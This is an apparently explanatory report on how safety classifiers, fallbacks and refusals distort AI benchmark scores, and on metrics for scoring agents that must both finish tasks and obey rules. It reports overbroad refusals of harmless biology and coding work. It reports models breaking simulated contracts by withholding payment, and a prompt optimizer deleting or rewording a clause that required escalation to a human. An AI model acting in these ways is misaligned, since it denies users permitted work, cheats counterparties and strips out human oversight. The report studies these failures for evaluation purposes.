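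The table shows the number of tasks solved on SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, calculated from the published percentages. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests work at the command line.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that needed a fallback | 195 of 262 (74.4%) | 23 of 267 (8.6%) |
| Solved, with fallback answers credited | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | 227 of 267 (85.0%) |
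| Solved, with fallback tasks as failures | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | 211 of 267 (79.0%) |
| Solved, among tasks without a fallback | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
| Solved, among tasks with a fallback | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |

Fable 5.1 scores 22.9%, 10.7% or 41.8% on SRE Bench, depending on the scoring method, and none of these figures measures its capability. The 22.9% includes 32 tasks that other models helped to solve. The 10.7% treats 195 tasks that Fable 5.1 could not finish as if it had tried and failed, even where it had done part of the work before the switch to another model. The 41.8% covers only a quarter of the benchmark, a subset determined by the classifiers.

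Without the classifiers, Fable 5.1 could have solved between 28 and 223 tasks (10.7% to 85.1%). On Terminal-Bench, the same calculation gives a range of 79.0% to 87.6%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

The low success rate on the rerouted SRE tasks might mean that those tasks were harder, that the fallback models were weaker, or that taking over a task partway through is difficult. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help separate these explanations. If it did about as well on the 195 as on the other 67, harder tasks would be an unlikely cause.

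The Vals Index once more gives little hint of any of this. It fell from 67.87% to 66.85% when fallback tasks counted as failures.

### Refusals that depend on subject and software

LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks in 10,552 runs. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio says the small and uneven samples made it difficult to compare the model numerically with Opus 5, so it instead describes cases where Fable 5.1 reasoned better. In one case, several tools disagreed about how many deletions a genome contained. Fable 5.1 counted only the deletions found by at least two tools, while Opus 5 counted every deletion reported by any tool. Such examples show that Fable 5.1 can avoid certain mistakes, but they don't show how often it does.

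The refusals varied by subject matter, as in DISCERN. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens, and it also refused some tasks with less obvious risks, such as working out how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

Refusal rates also depended on the software around the model. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the agent program Pi, but 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all benchmarks except those on biosecurity. A refusal rate measured in one program may therefore not hold in another.

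LatchBio also looked at when the refusals occurred. On biosecurity benchmarks, most came almost instantly, which suggests that a classifier had blocked the request itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the work had started. The median such run had already produced about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) and executed four commands. An evaluator who records such a run only as "refused" loses evidence, because the steps before the block may show whether the agent was approaching the task correctly.

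### A retest after the classifiers changed

Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it re-released Fable 5 in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks of professional work, tested the model both times. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these results for APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark with two equally weighted parts:

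| Part of APEX-SWE | June | After the re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Integration (building software) | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Observability (debugging from system data) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |

Mercor blames the new classifier, which it says flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. A second benchmark, which covers legal, banking and consulting work, supports this explanation because the classifier had little to flag there and the score barely changed. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had solved 246 of the second benchmark's 480 tasks, and the re-released model solved 243.

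Mercor does not report how many tasks were rerouted. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it did equally well on the rerouted debugging tasks, and those tasks were of typical difficulty, the classifier would have had to reroute about four-fifths of the debugging tasks to cause the whole drop. That share may be plausible, given that 74% of SRE Bench tasks needed a fallback under Fable 5.1. It would be smaller if Opus 4.8 is worse at debugging or if switching models partway through a task itself lowers the score.

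An evaluator with only the overall scores might conclude that the model had become worse at programming. Mercor writes that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", but attributes this to a different model doing much of the diagnosing.

### Anthropic's reasons and its own scores

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic argues that the safeguards have to be broad because the same question can come from a security professional or an attacker, or from a medical researcher or someone planning a biological weapon. It also expects attackers to try hard to get around the safeguards, since the model's skills are worth money to them. The company says it chose to release the model soon with overly broad safeguards and narrow them later. At launch, Fable 5 passed on most requests about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic admitted that some of these would be harmless.

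Anthropic also reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The rates on benchmarks are higher because benchmarks contain a large share of science and security questions, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things.

For its own scores, Anthropic tests Mythos 5 when it wants to show what the model can do and Fable 5 when it wants to show what customers get. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it published both:

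| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials. If the other trials were unaffected, the success rate in the fallback trials was about 18 percentage points lower than it would have been with Mythos 5. This comparison is close to the paired test that outside evaluators cannot run, and it estimates how much the safeguard lowers performance. But only four benchmarks in the summary table have scores for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic gives only a Mythos 5 score for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, where outside evaluators found many fallbacks.

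Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the central task. A score of zero would have reflected only the classifiers' blocking.

In the company's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks with fallback turned off. With fallback on, the system performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 handled the flagged requests. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits. Fable 5's result with fallback off is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the skill. It shows only that the classifiers work when nobody tries to evade them, because the test included no such attempts.

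### The critics' case

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. A score without the classifiers describes a model that the public cannot use, and a score with them describes a system that Anthropic can adjust at any time. Both points are sound, but "impossible" is too strong. Mythos 5's results directly measure the same weights, although outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and its chosen testers for them. The stronger complaint is the practical one that customers pay for a model without being able to tell from a headline score how much of its ability they will receive.

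A different objection concerned safeguards that users could not see. For two days after the launch, Anthropic's safeguard against frontier AI development altered Fable 5's own capabilities while the model was running, rather than passing requests to another model. Anthropic then replaced it with a visible fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that a visible fallback is less disruptive even if it triggers ten times as often. The hidden version affected only 0.03% of queries, but any user who got a strange result on a machine learning task had reason to suspect sabotage.

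When a safeguard hands a request to a fallback model, an evaluator can count the fallbacks and rescore the tasks, as Vals AI did. If a safeguard instead makes the model's own answers worse, the log shows no change of model, and the lost performance looks like inability.

### What outside scores cannot show

A score from outside Anthropic applies only to the version of the classifiers in use when the test was run. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials needed a fallback in Anthropic's June test, compared with 8.6% of Fable 5.1's trials in Vals AI's September test. The drop fits Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. But the model and the test setup also changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the classifiers.

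These benchmarks rarely label which items the developer permits. Anthropic may have good reason to forbid some of the cybersecurity tasks that were stopped, but the published scores that treat refusals as failures count every refusal against the model.

Deciding what counts as permitted is also difficult. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block", and adds that the classifiers will still block some harmless requests out of caution. If a harmless genetics question falls in an area the classifier is meant to block, Anthropic would not count blocking it as a false positive, although a biologist would call it a false block. Anthropic and LatchBio were probably using different definitions of permitted use, which may explain why Anthropic reported few false positives in biology in September, the same month that LatchBio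 found refusals across a wide range of biological work.

Anthropic's guide also lists classifiers of this kind in Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so the problem now extends beyond the Fable models. Evaluators have no common way of handling them. In the results quoted by *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Artificial Analysis labels Fable 5 "with fallback" and scores it at 60 points, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead is small enough that the rerouted tasks could determine which model ranks higher. Vals AI's *Methodology* explains how it calculates accuracy, cost and error bars but has no rule for refusals or fallbacks. To find out how Vals AI would count a refusal by Fable 5.2 or one of OpenAI's models, a reader has to look for a note on that model's page.

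## What a combined score rewards, and what to report

A company choosing between two agents has to rank them. Ranking by completion alone favors an agent that ignores the rules, and ranking by compliance alone favors one that does nothing. Joint success gives both agents a score of zero, which is the main argument for using it as the headline number.

The main argument against a combined score is that very different agents can get the same one. Suppose agent A completes 24 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 9 of those runs, while agent B completes 15 and breaks no rules. Both have 15 joint successes. Choosing A brings nine more finished tasks and nine violations. That could be a good trade if the violations are tactless remarks, but not if they are unauthorized payments.

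Joint success implicitly sets how much a violation counts against completed tasks. If A breaks no rules on the tasks it fails, its joint successes equal its completed tasks minus its violations (24 − 9), so each violation cancels one completed task. A violation on a failed task doesn't lower the score, because that run already scores zero. An agent that deletes the wrong records and then fails the task scores the same as one that declines it.

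### Pricing or capping violations

An evaluator can instead state the price of a violation, λ, openly:

score = completed tasks − λ × violations

In the example, joint success is the special case λ = 1. An evaluator who doesn't want to put a price on violations can cap them and choose the system that does the most work within the cap:

maximize expected utility, subject to P(violation) ≤ ε

The ranking of A and B depends on the price or the cap:

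| Rule for choosing | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint success | 15 | 15 | Tie |
| Completed tasks minus 0.5 per violation | 19.5 | 15 | A |
| Completed tasks minus 3 per violation | −3 | 15 | B |
| Most completed tasks, violations capped at 10% | 24 | 15 | A |
| Most completed tasks, violations capped at 5% | Excluded | 15 | B |

The capped version has a long history in the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 textbook. A Markov decision process mathematically models a series of choices with partly random results, and the constrained kind adds limits on the expected amount of unwanted results. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) uses this theory to build an ideal trading partner that earns as much as it can while keeping its contract with a probability of at least 95%.

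A cap has drawbacks too. Under a 5% cap, a system with a 4.9% violation rate passes and one with 5.1% fails, although the two are practically the same. Below the cap, a safer system gets no extra credit. The evaluator may also need hundreds of runs to show that the true rate is under the cap, even if no run contains a violation.

Reporting compliance and task completion separately shows which one needs work. In *HarmonyGuard*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard that checks each step of a web agent's reasoning for rule violations and for drift from the task. On rules about user consent in ST-WebAgentBench, the safeguard raised compliance from 88.7% to 92.5% and joint success (finishing the task while complying) from 3.4% to 4.7%. If both rates cover the same runs, the agent with the safeguard complied without finishing the task in about 88% of them. The low joint score therefore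 comes mainly from unfinished tasks, but a reader who saw only the 4.7% might blame rule-breaking.

### Balanced enforcement error

Evaluators of gates face a similar choice, because a gate can miss violations or flag legitimate runs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, tested a gate that checks tool calls against the rules in an agent's "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools. They summarize its mistakes as the balanced enforcement error:

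BEE = ½ × (share of violating runs missed + share of legitimate runs flagged)

A gate that flags everything scores 50%, and so does a gate that flags nothing, so neither extreme looks good.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, 72 that broke a rule and 80 that did not. Two of the alternatives, AgentSpec and Progent, check one proposed action at a time. The third, a language-model judge (Claude Opus 4.6), reads the whole run. The last three columns of this table give the weighted error when misses carry 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight, calculated from the published counts. The 50% column is the BEE.

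| Gate | Violations missed (of 72) | Legitimate runs flagged (of 80) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 3 | 8 | 9.4% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Language-model judge | 24 | 5 | 9.0% | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| AgentSpec | 38 | 12 | 18.8% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| Progent | 32 | 47 | 57.3% | 51.6% | 45.9% |

VIGIL has the lowest BEE by a wide margin. If false alarms matter most, the judge ranks slightly ahead of VIGIL, although a difference of three false alarms in 80 runs could be due to chance. If misses matter most, Progent ranks ahead of AgentSpec.

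Li and colleagues describe the BEE as treating a missed violation and a blocked legitimate run as equally bad. This is true only if violating and legitimate runs are equally common. If 1 run in 100 breaks a rule, weighting the two error rates equally makes one miss count as much as 99 false alarms. In 10,000 such runs, VIGIL would miss about 4 violations and flag 990 legitimate runs, while the judge would miss 33 and flag 619. A company that counted every error the same would choose the judge. VIGIL would be the better choice only if a miss were at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

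The BEE also leaves out utility. The runs were recordings, so the score cannot show whether an agent would finish its task after a block.

### Compliant utility

Joint success throws out a whole run for one violation. For long tasks, Sajja and Zimmermann use a finer measure that removes only what the agent gained while breaking the rules. In their simulation, a customer and a caterer carry out an 11-week contract, with payments and deliveries in alternating weeks. They add up the agent's results week by week:

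- If the agent kept the contract that week, its gain or loss counts in full.
- If it broke the contract, the week counts as min(gain − payment withheld, 0), so a gain becomes zero but a loss remains.

The "payment withheld" term applies only to customers, and only before the caterer has broken the contract. Suppose a customer receives all the food and then skips the last payment of $6. Its ordinary utility is $6 higher than if it had paid. The formula subtracts the withheld $6 from that week's gain of $0, so the week counts as −$6, the same as if the customer had paid.

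Three language models played the customer under 180 contracts. The caterer was a program that kept its side of the contract as far as it could, unless the customer broke the contract first. The last row of the table shows the results for a similar program playing the customer.

| Customer | Utility | Compliant utility | Games in which it broke the contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366.1 | 335.9 | 90.0% |
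| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 355.8 | 342.1 | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 347.1 | 338.6 | 27.2% |
| Conditionally compliant program | 343.8 | 343.8 | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest utility and the lowest compliant utility, usually because it withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. The program has the lowest utility and the highest compliant utility. On the same contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol's compliant utility was 7.8 lower than the program's (standard error 2.4), and Claude's was 5.2 lower (standard error 1.6). Both differences are probably real, but it is uncertain which of the two models has the lower compliant utility.

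Compliant utility depends on earnings as well as compliance, so it should not be read as a compliance score. Among the models that played the caterer, Gemini broke the contract least often (16.1% of games) but had the lowest compliant utility, because it earned less to begin with. The measure also leaves out the damage to the other side. A caterer that takes a payment and delivers nothing loses credit for that week's profit, but the formula subtracts nothing for the customer's missing meals.

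The models had been told to maximize their utility. When Sajja and Zimmermann added instructions not to break the contract first, or told the models about incentives such as repeat business, violations fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The models' earnings also fell, which suggests that much of their advantage had come from breaking contracts.

### Optimizing against a score that ignores correct refusals

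A flawed score does more damage when developers use it to improve a system. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a prompt optimizer, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The task was to label the sentiment of short texts from film reviews on a five-point scale, using Gemma 3 27B.

The instructions included a seven-clause contract. One clause required the model to escalate any text containing "film" or "movie" to a human instead of labeling it. The clause applied to 26% of the texts, but the optimizer's score counted only correct labels, so a perfect classifier would score 74% if it obeyed the clause and 100% if it ignored it. Acharya and colleagues then tested the final prompts on 2,210 new texts with a corrected score that credited required escalations and gave no credit for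 unnecessary ones.

They ran the same optimizer under four conditions, three times each:

| Treatment of the contract | Prompts with the clause changed or deleted | Optimizer's score | Corrected score | Required escalations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, so that no edit could reach it | 0% | 49.3% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| Editable, in separate sections | 98.2% | 59.8% | 41.4% | 0% |
| Editable, with the whole prompt as one section | 88.2% | 59.4% | 41.6% | 0.1% |
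| Editable, with an instruction not to edit it | 72.8% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

All three versions with editable sections beat the frozen contract by about 10 points on the score the optimizer could see, but scored about 17 points lower on the corrected score. Nearly all of the difference came from escalation, because on texts where the clause did not apply, sentiment accuracy was almost the same, at about 55.5% with the frozen contract and 56.2% with the editable versions.

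The reward for breaking the rule was smaller than 26 points because the model labels only about 56% of texts correctly. Going from full obedience to none would raise its score by about 15 points (26% × 56%).

The instruction not to edit the contract prevented the optimizer from deleting the clause, but it still reworded the clause in most versions. The reworded versions led to almost no escalations, so a check that the clause was still present would have missed the problem. The optimizer never touched the other clauses, such as the required output format, because obeying them did not lower the score.

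Freezing the clause did not fully protect it either. The original prompt produced 96.5% of the required escalations, but the optimized prompt with the frozen clause produced only 66.8%. Acharya and colleagues suggest that edits to the surrounding instructions partly overrode the clause. If the original prompt was about as accurate on the other texts, its corrected score would have been about 66%, higher than any optimized version's.

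The experiment covers one task, one model and three runs per condition, with a rule designed to conflict with the score. The optimizer also tried more prompts in the frozen condition (456, versus 336 to 408 in the others). No condition tested the most obvious remedy, optimizing against the corrected score, so the results do not show whether freezing would still help once the score credits correct escalations.

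### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

For a related reason, OpenAI changed what its training rewards. Its earlier models learned to classify a request as acceptable or harmful, then to answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) found this approach brittle. For example, o3 fully answered one request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture but flatly refused another that asked for the same details in slightly different words.

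Their method, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the request. One grader scores its safety *s* under OpenAI's policy from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = *h* × *s*

A seriously unsafe answer earns zero no matter how helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it doesn't help the user. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative can earn a good reward. OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5.

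The stated aim is to maximize helpfulness within the safety policy, but multiplying helpfulness (*h*) by safety (*s*) does not strictly enforce that policy. A borderline violation can earn a higher reward than a fully safe answer if it is helpful enough. For example, an answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 earns 0.54, while a fully safe answer with *h* = 0.5 earns 0.5. Yuan and colleagues contrast their method with Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that treats safety as a constraint.

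Two comparisons tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled comparison used two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways.

- In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety on clearly benign or malicious prompts stayed about the same.
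- GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.
- On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.
- Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe in the controlled comparison, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

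The controlled comparison and the human ratings are the strongest evidence for the method. The automated graders' helpfulness scores are weaker evidence, because they average only over safe responses and so have the same selection problem as an answered-only score. The scale also favors the new method, because it gives a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and a refusal with safety information 2. This accounts for part of the gain of more than one point on malicious prompts.

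In the controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues also report a small drop in safety on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. They argue that the additional failures are probably less severe.

Another objection is that the middle course that safe-completion training encourages, a general answer without operational details, can still be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. Across 20 models, general answers to the dual-use versions were often unsafe because they still revealed useful mechanisms or weak points. Answers were unsafe much less often when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task.

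Uppaal and colleagues also multiply safety by helpfulness. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. A score of 1 is not a realistic target, because malicious requests leave little room for safe help. The researchers also report how often a model is safe on every version of a task, which an average does not show. GPT-5.4 also generated the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both checked them and graded the answers. The study tests whole models, so it cannot isolate the effect of safe-completion training.

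*ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. A score that gives every refusal zero does not measure this improvement.

### A minimum report

Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the counts behind a combined score, so that readers can apply their own prices and caps. The following invented example covers a customer-service agent with a gate and a fallback model. The evaluator sends it 400 requests that the contract permits and 97 that it forbids, and records how each one ended:

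| Outcome | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by the tested model | 320 | 0 |
| Transformed by the gate, then delivered | 20 | 7 |
| Refused by the model | 10 | 52 |
| Blocked, with no further answer | 14 | 33 |
| Blocked, then answered by the fallback model | 26 | 3 |
| Nothing useful done | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 97 |

The evaluator then checks what the system delivered and did. On permitted requests, the tested model completed 300 tasks, including some where the gate edited its reply, but in 12 of those runs it broke the rule that requires customers to confirm a payment. That rule applied to 150 permitted requests. The fallback model completed 16 more tasks without breaking any rules. On forbidden requests, the gate stopped or edited 19 attempted violations, and none took effect.

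| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed violations on forbidden requests | 0 of 97 | 0% | 0% to 3.0% |
| Attempted violations on forbidden requests | 19 of 97 | 19.6% | 12.9% to 28.6% |
| Violations of the payment rule where it applied | 12 of 150 | 8.0% | 4.6% to 13.5% |
| False blocks | 50 of 400 | 12.5% | 9.6% to 16.1% |
| Coverage of permitted requests | 340 of 400 | 85.0% | 81.2% to 88.2% |
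| Fallback share of permitted requests | 26 of 400 | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.4% |
| Joint success, tested model only | 288 of 400 | 72.0% | 67.4% to 76.2% |
| Joint success, including the fallback model | 304 of 400 | 76.0% | 71.6% to 79.9% |

The false blocks include the 26 requests that the fallback model answered, because the gate had stopped the tested model from doing permitted work. They also include the tested model's 10 refusals. Listing refusals separately lets readers apply a different rule, such as SABER's rule that an unnecessary refusal counts as a failure.

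The report also has to state the versions of the model, the gate and the fallback model, the test date, the agent software, the gate's settings, and whether the agent receives a reason when the gate blocks it. Without the gate's version, a reader cannot tell whether the 12.5% false-block rate still applies after an update. If the evaluator can switch the gate off, the report should give the same counts with it off.

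Zero violations in 97 trials is weaker evidence than it may appear. If the true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)^97. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.0%:

1 − 0.05^(1/97) ≈ 0.030

At the 95% confidence level, the system could therefore still violate the contract on up to about 3 in 100 forbidden requests. This is a one-sided limit, roughly equal to 3 divided by the number of trials. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 3.7%.

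A company with a 5% cap on this kind of violation could accept the result, but one with a 1% cap could not. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a violation, or 473 if one occurs. Repeating a request or testing close variants of it provides less evidence than the same number of independent trials. The upper limit on the rate also applies only to requests like those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who looks for requests the gate will miss.
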